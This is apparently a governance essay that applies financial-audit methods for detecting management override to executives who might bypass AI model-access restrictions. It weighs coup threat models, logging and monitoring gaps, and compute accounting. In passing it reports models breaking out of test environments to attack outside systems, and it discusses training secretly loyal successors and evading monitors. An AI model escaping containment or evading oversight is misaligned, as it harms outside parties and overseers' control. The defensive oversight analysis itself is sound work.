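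Managers may also behave differently if they know the auditor is considering how they might act. According to the University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand*, Chez Sealy and other researchers found that managers were less likely to commit fraud when told that auditors would consider how managers might manipulate the accounts or react to the audit. Managers who committed fraud anyway put more effort into hiding it. An audit that deters more fraud could therefore catch a smaller share of what remains.

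### The audit committee's part

External auditors visit for part of the year, while the audit committee can watch executives throughout it. In 2005 the American accountants' institute published guidance for these committees, AICPA's *Management override of internal controls* (2005). A 2016 update made relatively minor changes, and the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Audit Committee Package* (2017), from a public utility in California, reproduces it. The guide recommends six actions:

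1. Keep a sceptical attitude towards management.
2. Learn how the business makes money.
3. Brainstorm about how fraud could happen.
4. Use the code of conduct to judge the company's culture.
5. Build a strong whistleblower programme.
6. Develop sources of information beyond senior management.

The first action requires committee members to set aside any belief that the executives are honest, because in the AICPA's view most overrides are the work of "good executives gone bad". They also need to understand what drives profit and how executives earn their bonuses. If they know the finance chief receives a large bonus at $50 million of profit, they will look more carefully at a result of $50.1 million. They can also challenge an unrealistic budget before anyone feels pressure to falsify the results. The AICPA recommends holding at least part of the brainstorming without managers present.

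A company's code of conduct is useful mainly as a benchmark. The committee can compare executives' behavior with the code and survey employees on whether they think their bosses take it seriously.

The whistleblower programme is probably the most important of the six actions, since tips expose more known frauds than any other method. The AICPA says every complaint about senior management should go automatically to the audit committee, without passing through managers or other staff. Internal auditors can check this by sending a test complaint about the finance chief and seeing who receives it. Employees also have to trust the hotline, and some at HealthSouth did not. The AICPA adds that opening a hotline to suppliers, customers and others can increase reports by about half.

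The sixth action is for the committee to talk regularly to internal auditors, external auditors, the board's compensation committee and key employees. Suppose the finance chief reports an excellent final quarter but the head of sales describes a poor one. One of them may be mistaken, but the AICPA notes that such inconsistencies can be a sign of override. It recommends that the head of internal audit meet the committee privately at every meeting, and that the committee make the final decision on dismissing or transferring senior internal auditors. WorldCom's internal auditors might have looked into Sullivan's own area sooner if he had not been their boss.

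This guidance is not binding, and it comes with no evidence that committees following it find more overrides. Its success also depends on people outside the executive's control, because a committee whose members owe their seats to the chief executive could carry out all six actions and still avoid asking awkward questions.

### What ISA 240 (Revised) changes

The revised international standard keeps the same three procedures but makes several of them stricter. Paragraph 49 of the text that IAASA reproduces requires auditors to gather evidence that the list of journal entries and other adjustments from the whole period is complete, which the old version did not explicitly require. Auditors must select entries made after the books have closed as well as those made at the end of the period. They must now "determine" whether to test entries from the rest of the period, where the old standard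 only required them to "consider" it.

The retrospective review of estimates moves earlier in the audit, to the risk assessment stage, so a pattern of favourable errors can influence the rest of the plan. If the auditor finds signs of bias, paragraph 51 requires the auditor to re-evaluate the estimates as a whole. An auditor who had accepted each of the five invented errors separately would therefore have to consider their $3 million total.

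The revision also drops a sentence that allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. This may change little in practice, because auditors still have no duty to investigate until something makes them doubt a document, and a competent forgery might never raise that doubt.

Auditors must now find out how a company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one, and how managers and the board deal with allegations of fraud. This gives an auditor a reason to ask who reads complaints about the chief executive. The auditing standard doesn't require a company to set up a hotline or to keep executives away from an existing one.

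Some published audit reports have a section on "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in the audit. Auditors must now also consider which fraud-related matters belong there and give them a heading that makes the connection with fraud clear. Investors may learn more about where the auditor looked, but so may executives planning to override controls the following year.

In the United States, the PCAOB has a project to revise AS 2401, partly to take account of new technology.

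## Model-access restrictions and the leaders who can lift them

Financial auditors look for override in the ledger, because a false profit figure must eventually appear in the accounts. An executive who bypasses a restriction on an AI model gains the use of a model or a copy of one, and may never touch the accounts. Whether that is an override depends on what the company had restricted and who was allowed to make exceptions.

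### What AI companies restrict

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further. The developer builds some safety measures into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that run alongside the model, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests.

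Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers two models with identical weights but different restrictions, according to ai.rud.is (2026). Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers than Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. An employee who can run the weights directly needs no invitation and may not be subject to the classifiers.

| What the company restricts | What the restriction is meant to prevent | Who needs an exception |
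|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying the model or running it elsewhere | Engineers who load it onto servers |
| Helpful-only models, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals | Getting help that the public version would refuse | Researchers who measure how dangerous the model could be |
| Use without safeguards or logging | Dangerous requests, and requests that leave no record | Staff who test the safeguards |
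| Changes to training or system instructions | Altering how the model behaves for other people | Staff who prepare new versions |

Most people who need exceptions are engineers and researchers. A chief executive seldom needs the model weights for work, so a request for them should look odder than a finance chief's request to post an accounting entry. Staff could still find it hard to refuse, and the executive could give a plausible reason, such as preparing a demonstration for investors.

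System instructions are text that the company places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Someone can edit them in minutes, and the edit can affect every user at once, whereas retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, which colleagues would probably notice.

Blocking and logging sometimes depend on the same setting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes these figures from the company's August 2026 risk report. It attributes the gap to a setting that was meant only for internal use and turned off both blocking and logging.

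That was a control failure, since the account describes a misapplied setting and not an executive's order. But an executive who wanted to use a model without restrictions or records might need only a similar setting. The gap also lasted eleven months at a company that publishes more than most about its safeguards.

### Why leaders' access might matter

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person or a small group could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They count the leaders of AI companies, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to do it.

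Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people. Soldiers have to obey and civil servants have to keep working, so their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a check on leaders. AI that can do their jobs would remove that check. The authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that outperforms human experts.

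Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect that fewer employees will have full access as the models become more dangerous, and that fewer will need it once AI does most of the research. These limits might not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on the grounds of productivity or legal liability. Davidson and colleagues think employees would find it hard to prevent this even if they wanted to.

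An executive with access to an unrestricted model could ask it for help with strategy, cyberattacks or weapons. The executive could also have the model train its successors to be secretly loyal, and those successors might later run military equipment. WorldCom's management needed a willing person for each step of the fraud, but a leader with a capable enough model might not need any. Forethought therefore recommends that security against unauthorised use of unrestricted models be "robust against senior executives".

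Some evidence suggests that companies keep their best models to themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model that the company will use only internally and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The gap between this model and Mythos 5 is smaller than the gap between two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The example therefore supports the claim that some capability stays inside the company, but not the claim that one company will pull far ahead of everyone else.

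A sceptic could reply that the argument needs too many things to go wrong together. One company has to get a long lead, its staff have to miss or tolerate what the leader is doing, and in several of the scenarios the military has to put AI in charge of weapons. Davidson and colleagues concede that all of this depends on AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities. A chief executive whose rivals are only a few months behind has little monopoly. A restriction that binds the chief executive also gives power to whoever can lift it, who may be no more accountable.

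This is a good reason to think a coup is unlikely, but a weaker reason to leave executives unrestricted. Models have improved a lot since April 2025, so the objection about capabilities is getting weaker. An executive can also misuse a model without wanting a coup. Ordinary override cases have more mundane motives, such as hitting a target or hiding a breach of the rules, and similar motives exist at AI companies. An executive might skip a safety review to meet a launch date, or use an unlogged model to find out what a competitor is doing.

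Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They answer that no leader can remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, alone, and that a leader may never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears. The strength of this answer depends on the restriction.

### What companies say they do

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind which safeguards they required when many of their staff could use a new model. Two companies said they restricted helpful-only models and gave time-limited access to staff who applied with a legitimate research need. One of them also said it logged all internal model inputs and outputs and kept the logs for at least 30 days. The other said it ran protections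 against misuse while the model was answering.

OpenAI chose none of the listed safeguards. It referred to its Preparedness Framework, under which a model with "Critical" capabilities would need additional protection during development, and said it had no such model at the time. Another company replied that its approach was "nuanced" and varied with the product and the type of harm. One of the listed options was analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, and none of these answers included it.

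The survey's options did not distinguish executives from other staff. A rule that employees must apply to use a helpful-only model is useful, but its effect on a chief executive depends on who reviews the chief executive's application. The companies also reported on themselves, and the survey did not test their answers.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures that included requiring several people to approve any access to its model weights. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible, and the person requesting it would need a hardware device, a written justification and an employee's approval. The company also planned to monitor access to the weights and to plant fake weights as a trap for intruders.

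These measures resemble the three-person rule for journal entries and have the same limit, because the employee who approves a request works for the same chief executive as everyone else. The 2024 plans also assign oversight of the security programme to an "Executive Risk Council" sponsored by the company's executives. That makes sense against outside thieves, whom the executives want to keep out, but it offers little protection against the executives themselves.

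The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a plan for AI that can automate AI research. Under that plan, the company intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and artificial. The policy describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. In August, ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An auditor would want to know whether any executives were among the people not monitored.

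### Whether the rules cover the chief executive

Anthropic's policy has a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends controls that limit the ability of employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round an internal usage policy. These controls would also cover the most privileged technical staff.

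Anthropic's own plan has no equivalent sentence about the chief executive, and the company states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. The recommendation also applies only if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress.

The recommendation could become closer to a promise in one case. If Anthropic builds a model above that threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company commits to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" the recommendations. Forethought would worry most about a leader's access in this situation. Under this wording, the company could still decide that a particular control on the chief executive is unnecessary.

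Elsewhere in the policy, the chief executive makes most of the decisions. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and judge whether it is adequate. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks of other companies' models.

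Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the recipients must be a board member. The main policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, although Anthropic has a separate, more detailed policy on reporting. The American accountants' guidance for audit committees is stricter, because every complaint about senior management would go to the committee automatically.

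Anthropic's treatment of insiders has changed over time, and its current position is not easy to determine. In May 2025, the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it applied to its most capable models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An executive who could get temporary access by asking would therefore have been a sophisticated insider and outside the standard.

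Anthropic explained the exclusion by saying that its main concern at that level was large numbers of people getting unguarded help with weapons. It said this was more likely to happen through people tricking the public model than through someone stealing the weights, which only a few employees would be capable of doing. That reasoning covers stolen weights and terrorism, but not a leader who misuses a model inside the company.

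The July 2026 policy mentions the exclusion only in its history of past changes. Anthropic no longer defines security standards in the old way, so strictly speaking it has no current standard that could exclude insiders. The company promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but it designed them to a standard that left out sophisticated insiders, so it could keep the promise without adding any defence against them. Only the industry recommendation includes a clear call for such a defence.

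Habryka also disputed who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so their executives have power over machines that hold the weights. Anthropic staff replied that a threat from those executives was out of scope under the May 2025 change, and one doubted that such companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka thought this reading stretched the word "insider" to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. Anthropic staff denied that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Whoever is right, a statement that "leaders" cannot reach a model should name the companies whose leaders it covers.

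### How strong a restriction can be

Restrictions differ in what a leader would need in order to lift them. They also differ in how many people would find out.

| Restriction | What a leader needs in order to lift it | Power the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Staff who do not object | Rewriting the policy or granting exceptions |
| System permission | An administrator who will change a setting | Appointing and dismissing administrators |
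| Two-person authorisation | Two willing approvers | Deciding who the approvers are |
| Tamper-evident log held outside | Nothing, but the use leaves a record | Deciding which systems write to the log |
| Lock needing an outsider's key | The outsider's agreement | Replacing the key holder, or commissioning a new system without the lock |

A written policy on its own stops only people who are willing to follow it, but if it is published, leaders cannot change it quietly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced that approach with the current one, which separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Critics can object to the change, but it was not an override. The policy requires the board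 to approve changes and the company to publish them, so anyone can compare the versions.

A system permission blocks a request unless the person's account has the right setting. A leader without the setting has to involve someone else, which creates a witness and usually a record. But the witness is a subordinate, and an administrator may see nothing strange in giving the chief executive access to the company's own product.

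A large pool of approvers is convenient, but it makes two-person authorisation much weaker if the chief executive can choose whom to ask. Suppose ten employees are authorised to approve the release of model weights, and each has a 30 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request from the chief executive. If the system assigns two of them at random, the chance that both agree is 9 percent. If the chief executive can approach any of the ten, the chance that at least two would agree is about 85 percent. These figures assume that the employees decide independently. Anyone who refused might report the request, but at WorldCom several refusals did not stop the fraud.

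A tamper-evident log makes the use of a model harder to hide, though it does not prevent it. In a simple design, each entry carries a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, the codes from there onwards no longer match, and an outsider with a copy of the latest code can detect the change. If the company held the only copy, it could recalculate every code without being caught. The codes protect only entries that reach the log, so they would not have helped when a misapplied setting at Anthropic switched off logging for contractors.

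The strongest restriction is one that nobody can lift unless someone outside the company takes part. The internet's domain name system has used this kind of restriction since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The whole chain depends on one key, called the root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the root key in special hardware at two guarded sites in the United States.

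ICANN's chief executive cannot use the root key just by ordering staff to do so. People use the root key about four times a year, in a formal ceremony at one of the sites. Each site has seven assigned volunteers from the internet's technical community, none of whom works for ICANN. Each volunteer holds a physical key to a box containing a smart card, and the hardware needs at least three of the seven cards to work. The participants follow a published script, an auditor attends, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

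In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several volunteers mailed their keys to ICANN and watched the ceremony by video. ICANN had explained the plan publicly, and the exception was authorised, well justified and thoroughly recorded. For a while, though, the volunteers were relying on the staff, which the arrangement normally avoids.

An AI company could use a similar lock, but it would protect less. ICANN's leaders would gain little by abandoning the root key and making a new one, because computers would go on trusting the old key until their operators installed the replacement. An AI company's leaders can use a model without anyone outside the company accepting it first. A second copy of the weights would work as well as the first, and so would a new model trained on machines without the lock. An outsider would therefore also want compute accounting, which tracks all use of computing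 power so that undeclared training or model use shows up as a gap.

The ceremony is also slow. ICANN needs only four a year, but an AI company's staff use its models all day. Requiring an outsider's key is practical for rare and serious actions, such as moving weights to a new site or turning off logging for an entire system, but not for every internal use of a helpful-only model. Even for rare actions, the company would need a way to act in an emergency when the key holder was asleep or ill, and that procedure would need its own safeguards against the leaders.

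Leaders also keep the ordinary power to reorganise the company. In 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the reasonable defence that warnings sent to a central team can be filed away while the people closest to the models carry on. The leaders were entitled to make this decision, but if executives can dissolve the team that operates a restriction, the restriction lasts only as long as they want it to, however good the software is.

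### Reported episodes

Under COSO's definition, an alarming decision by an AI company's leaders is an override only if they overrule a prescribed policy or procedure for an illegitimate purpose. Published accounts often leave out at least one of these elements: the policy or procedure, the act of overruling it, or the illegitimate purpose.

The closest case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need this review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said that.

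Hagey's account does not establish whether Altman knew the statement was untrue or had misunderstood the lawyer. If he knew, he was trying to use his word as chief executive to override a real control. If Murati had not checked, the company might have recorded an exemption based on legal advice, and a later auditor would have had to ask the lawyer to distinguish it from an ordinary authorised exception.

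xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May 2025, Grok began raising racial politics in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the instructions in breach of its policies and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

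By xAI's account, an employee made the February change without permission, and there may have been very little control to bypass. The May change fits the definition of override better because someone bypassed an existing review process, but xAI did not disclose the person's name or rank. It was an override if a senior manager ordered the change for an illegitimate purpose, whereas a junior engineer would have been evading a control. Calling the change "unauthorised" does little to settle this, since the company's leaders decide what counts as authorised. Publishing Grok's instructions was useful because outsiders can now look for changes, but they still have to trust that Grok runs on the published text.

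The third episode came to light in September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a New York Times story in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

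On these facts, the executives made a lawful decision, and apparently a bad one. The employees were asking for more protection, and the story mentions no existing rule that the executives set aside. The case would be different if OpenAI's procedures had required the monitoring and the executives had waived it to protect a release date. Their purpose would then matter, as would whether they told the board about the waiver. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledged that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, which looks more like controls failing than leaders bypassing them.

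*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every security report seriously, has channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development while it strengthens its testing. Yang also relays employees' statements that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. If so, a restriction that named only the chief executive would not cover the two people best placed to lift it.

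According to five people interviewed for Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They argued that the company guarded its technical secrets so poorly that a foreign government or another outsider could get hold of them. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. As at WorldCom, weak controls make it hard to tell whether anyone overrode them. But WorldCom's executives hid their entries from the board, whereas OpenAI's board had heard the complaints and could have asked for stronger controls.

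## Testing whether leaders have bypassed model-access restrictions

An auditor can look for bypassed restrictions in access records and computer logs, using methods much like those AS 2401 requires when testing for management override in the accounts.

| Financial procedure | Counterpart for model access | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry testing | Review of access grants, permission changes and safeguard exceptions | Each grant with the company's rules |
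| Review of past estimates | Review of past exceptions | The stated need with the actual use |
| Business-purpose test | Review of unusual grants | The stated purpose with independent evidence |
| Interviews with accounting staff | Interviews with the engineers who administer access | What the engineers know with what the records show |

### Reviewing access grants

Suppose an AI company recorded 12,000 grants for its restricted models last year, including permission changes and exceptions to safeguards. Each grant should have a ticket recording the request, the reason and the approval. The auditor runs four filters over the whole list.

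| Filter | Grants selected |
|---|---|
| No ticket | 31 |
| Approval came after the access began | 38 |
| The approver reports to the requester | 9 |
| The account belongs to an executive or an executive's assistant | 22 |

The filters produce 100 matches, but 15 grants match two filters, so the auditor reads all 85 distinct grants. If six of the 12,000 grants were improper, a random sample of 85 would include at least one of them only about 4 percent of the time.

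The third filter needs both access and personnel records from the day of each approval. A staff list from December would not show that an approver reported to the requester in March if the approver has since changed teams.

Of the 85 grants, 58 have a good explanation, such as an emergency in which the company's rules let staff approve access the next morning. Another 19 broke the rules, mostly through late paperwork, with nothing to suggest a bad purpose. The remaining eight need further investigation. In one of them, the chief product officer's office asked for an exception that turned off logging on a helpful-only model for a two-hour demonstration to investors, and a director who reports to that officer approved it.

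A careful executive could avoid all four filters, as the finance chief did with the freight entry in November. The executive could get a researcher with a genuine project to request access, then use the model on the researcher's computer. Some leaders may not need a grant, such as a founder who still has administrator rights from the company's early days. The auditor should therefore also list everyone who can reach a restricted model without a new grant, and examine how they used it.

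### Comparing the stated need with the use

Auditors review last year's estimates to see whether managers' errors were all in the same direction. Reviewers of model access can similarly compare what people said they needed when they requested an exception with what they then did. An auditor may wait years to check an estimate of the loss from a lawsuit, but most access exceptions end within days or weeks, so reviewers can make this comparison much sooner.

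| Exception | Stated need | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, helpful-only model | 300 test questions over two weeks | 290 test questions in nine days |
| Security team, blocking classifiers off | 5,000 prompts | 400 prompts |
| Engineer, copying weights to a new site | One copy | One copy |
| Chief product officer's office, logging off | Two-hour demonstration | Unknown, and the exception stayed live for 19 days |

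The security team asked for over twelve times what it used. That may be ordinary caution, but if its requests are always this large, the approvers are granting much more access than anyone needs, and someone could misuse the surplus without breaking the terms of the exception.

The comparison with estimates fails in the last row. An estimate can nearly always be compared with an actual outcome eventually, but an exception from logging removes the record an auditor would need to judge that exception. A company can reduce this problem by granting exceptions from logging and from the classifiers separately, so that staff who need the classifiers off still leave a log.

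### Unusual grants

For a significant unusual transaction, the auditor reads the documents and checks whether they fit the purpose managers gave. The auditor can do the same with the demonstration. The visitor register and the investors confirm that it took place from 2 to 4 p.m., but that doesn't explain why it required an unlogged model or why nobody ended the exception at 4.

Mismatches to look for in any unusual grant include access that outlasts the task, access to a more dangerous model than the task requires, and a request from someone whose job doesn't involve the model.

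The test is weaker for model access than for finance. The invented sale to Alder had a contract, a payment and another company that the auditor could question, while most access grants involve nobody outside the company. The purpose of the access can also be hard to judge, even with a full transcript, because people who test a model's dangerous abilities ask it for help with weapons as part of their job. An auditor would need the test plan, and probably a specialist, to tell their questions from an executive's.

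### Asking the engineers

The engineers who administer access are in much the same position as the accountants who post journal entries. An auditor could ask whether anyone has told them to grant access without a ticket, who can turn off logging, and when anyone last did so.

Engineers may also have useful knowledge without realising it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, suggests showing employees the declarations that relate to their own work. An employee who knows of no violation may still notice that a declaration is wrong. In the example, the auditor could show an engineer the list of people with access to the helpful-only model and ask who is missing.

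Outside reviewers have already conducted interviews of this kind. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, interviewed key Anthropic employees for its review of the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic also gave METR written answers and unredacted documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. Both reviews were about models that might misbehave, but reviewers would put questions about leaders to many of the same people.

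These engineers are harder to protect than a large accounts department. If only four people can change the logging settings and the auditor learns of an improper change, the executive has four suspects. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees spend the same length of time in a building secured by the inspectors, so that nobody can tell who talked. An auditor could interview every administrator for an hour, whether or not there was much to discuss. This wouldn't help if the executive had changed the setting personally and no engineer knew.

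### Why completeness is the main difficulty

All of these procedures start from a list of grants or uses, and that list may omit the most serious override. Financial auditors have the same worry about journal entries, but double-entry bookkeeping requires every false entry to have a matching amount elsewhere in the accounts. To inflate income, HealthSouth's staff also had to record equipment that didn't exist, which an auditor could have looked for.

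An access log is a single list. If someone runs a model without writing to the log, no other total goes wrong.

Auditors can partly reconcile access permissions, as they would an account balance. If 1,400 permissions were active at the start of the year, and the records show 12,000 granted and 11,700 expired or withdrawn, 1,700 should be active at the end. If the system lists 1,703, the auditor has three to investigate. But if an administrator gave an executive access in May and removed it in June without recording either step, the year-end total would be unchanged. The reconciliation also doesn't show who used a model, because it counts only permissions.

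Anthropic's recent searches of its own records show how much the result depends on which records are searched. In 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had attacked real outside systems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had not noticed them until this search, which events at OpenAI had prompted. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a much larger search brought the number of incidents to four. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet and no executive was involved, but Casar's questions are the right ones to ask about any search for management override.

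Sometimes there is no record to search. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor covered with its automated offline monitoring. The report also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but the public version omits the details. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, but these may not stop an executive who does so deliberately.

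An auditor can check whether a log is complete by having staff run sessions that should appear in it. If they run 20 sessions with a restricted model, using every route the engineers can think of, and only 18 appear in the log, the two missing sessions suggest that some routes bypass it. In a more aggressive test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had patched by August. Both tests miss any route that nobody thought to try.

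### Compute accounting

Running a large model takes specialised processors and a lot of electricity, so even an unlogged session uses resources that the auditor can measure. Compute accounting checks this use against the logged sessions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a company could use compute accounting to prove that it ran no undisclosed jobs. If the jobs it can verify add up to its data centres' full capacity, there was no room for any others.

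In the example, the access log for the helpful-only model totals 9,200 processor-hours (a processor-hour is one processor running for an hour). An independent meter on the machines that run the model recorded 9,650.

| Item | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Recorded by the meter | 9,650 |
| Recorded in the access log | 9,200 |
| Gap | 450 |
| Explained: loading the model and restarting after crashes | 200 |
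| Explained: hardware tests | 164 |
| Explained: the investor demonstration, two hours on eight processors | 16 |
| Not explained | 70 |

The 70 processor-hours are less than 1 percent of the total, and the auditor might put them down to measurement error if they were scattered through the year. Six of them are scattered, but the other 64 fall on two nights during the 19 days when logging was off. All eight processors ran for four hours each night. If the model writes 50 words a second using all eight, it could have written about 1.4 million words in that time.

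The auditor now has an exception, two dates and an amount of computing, but does not know who the user was. Building-entry records and remote logins might identify them. An engineer may have noticed the open exception and used it to run a test, which would be a control failure, not an override. The auditor should also check the 380 explained hours against crash reports and test schedules, because the explanations come from the people who run the machines, and someone who wanted to hide hours could label them "hardware tests".

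### How to measure the use of processors

The meter in the example is simpler than any existing method of checking on a company that might cheat. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the computing a data centre did with the computing its owner declared.

The first method compares the hours processors were active with the hours the declared jobs should have taken. Suppose a processor can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the company declares jobs totalling 1.44 × 10²² operations. These jobs would take 10,000 processor-hours at 40 percent efficiency, or 8,000 at 50 percent. If the company declares 10,000 hours but achieved 50 percent, it has 2,000 hours to spare for something else. An inspector can guard against this by assuming 50 percent efficiency, but then an honest company that managed only 40 percent will have 2,000 hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues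 say that real efficiency ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers did their job.

A second method estimates the number of operations from physical measurements such as power. But processors often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that the company declares as 10²⁵ operations when the processors did 1.5 × 10²⁵, an innocent difference equal to half the declared run.

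Power readings alone are a poor guide to hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured NVIDIA A100 processors and calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's capacity for the declared type of calculation. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster type. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent at best. For 9,650 processor-hours, that is about 570 hours, more than the gap in the example.

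The third method checks whether each processor's electrical activity matches the work its owner declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one processor and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the electrical patterns of idling and answering prompts, then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of answering prompts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

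But the program depends on an honest recording of the declared work, and the operator can tamper with that recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable. It also caused no false alarms that might have revealed the tampering. Kimpson used a very small model on a single processor and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts to it.

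A more basic problem with using this method to detect override is that an executive's secret queries to a restricted model would probably look just like authorised use on a current sensor. The method can distinguish training from answering prompts, but in both cases the model is answering prompts. The auditor would have to match the times of activity to the access log, as in the example.

### How ready compute accounting is

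In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year away. But seven months later, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) called it technically challenging and expected auditors in less intensive audits to take companies' claims about computing on trust. They thought audits that relied on detailed compute accounting might be possible in early 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

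Most of this research is also designed to detect much larger uses of computing power. Baker and colleagues set out to detect the use of thousands of processors for months, which is what a state would need to break a treaty on AI development. An executive's use of eight processors for two nights would be far too small to notice.

A company's auditor has some advantages over a treaty inspector. The auditor can read the company's job schedules and question its staff. If the company rents its machines, the auditor can also check the cloud provider's bill, which, like a bank statement, comes from outside the company and is hard for an executive to change. The bill doesn't show what the machines were doing. Still, auditors can probably make a rough comparison of bills, schedules and access logs today, which would find some gaps but couldn't rule out small ones.

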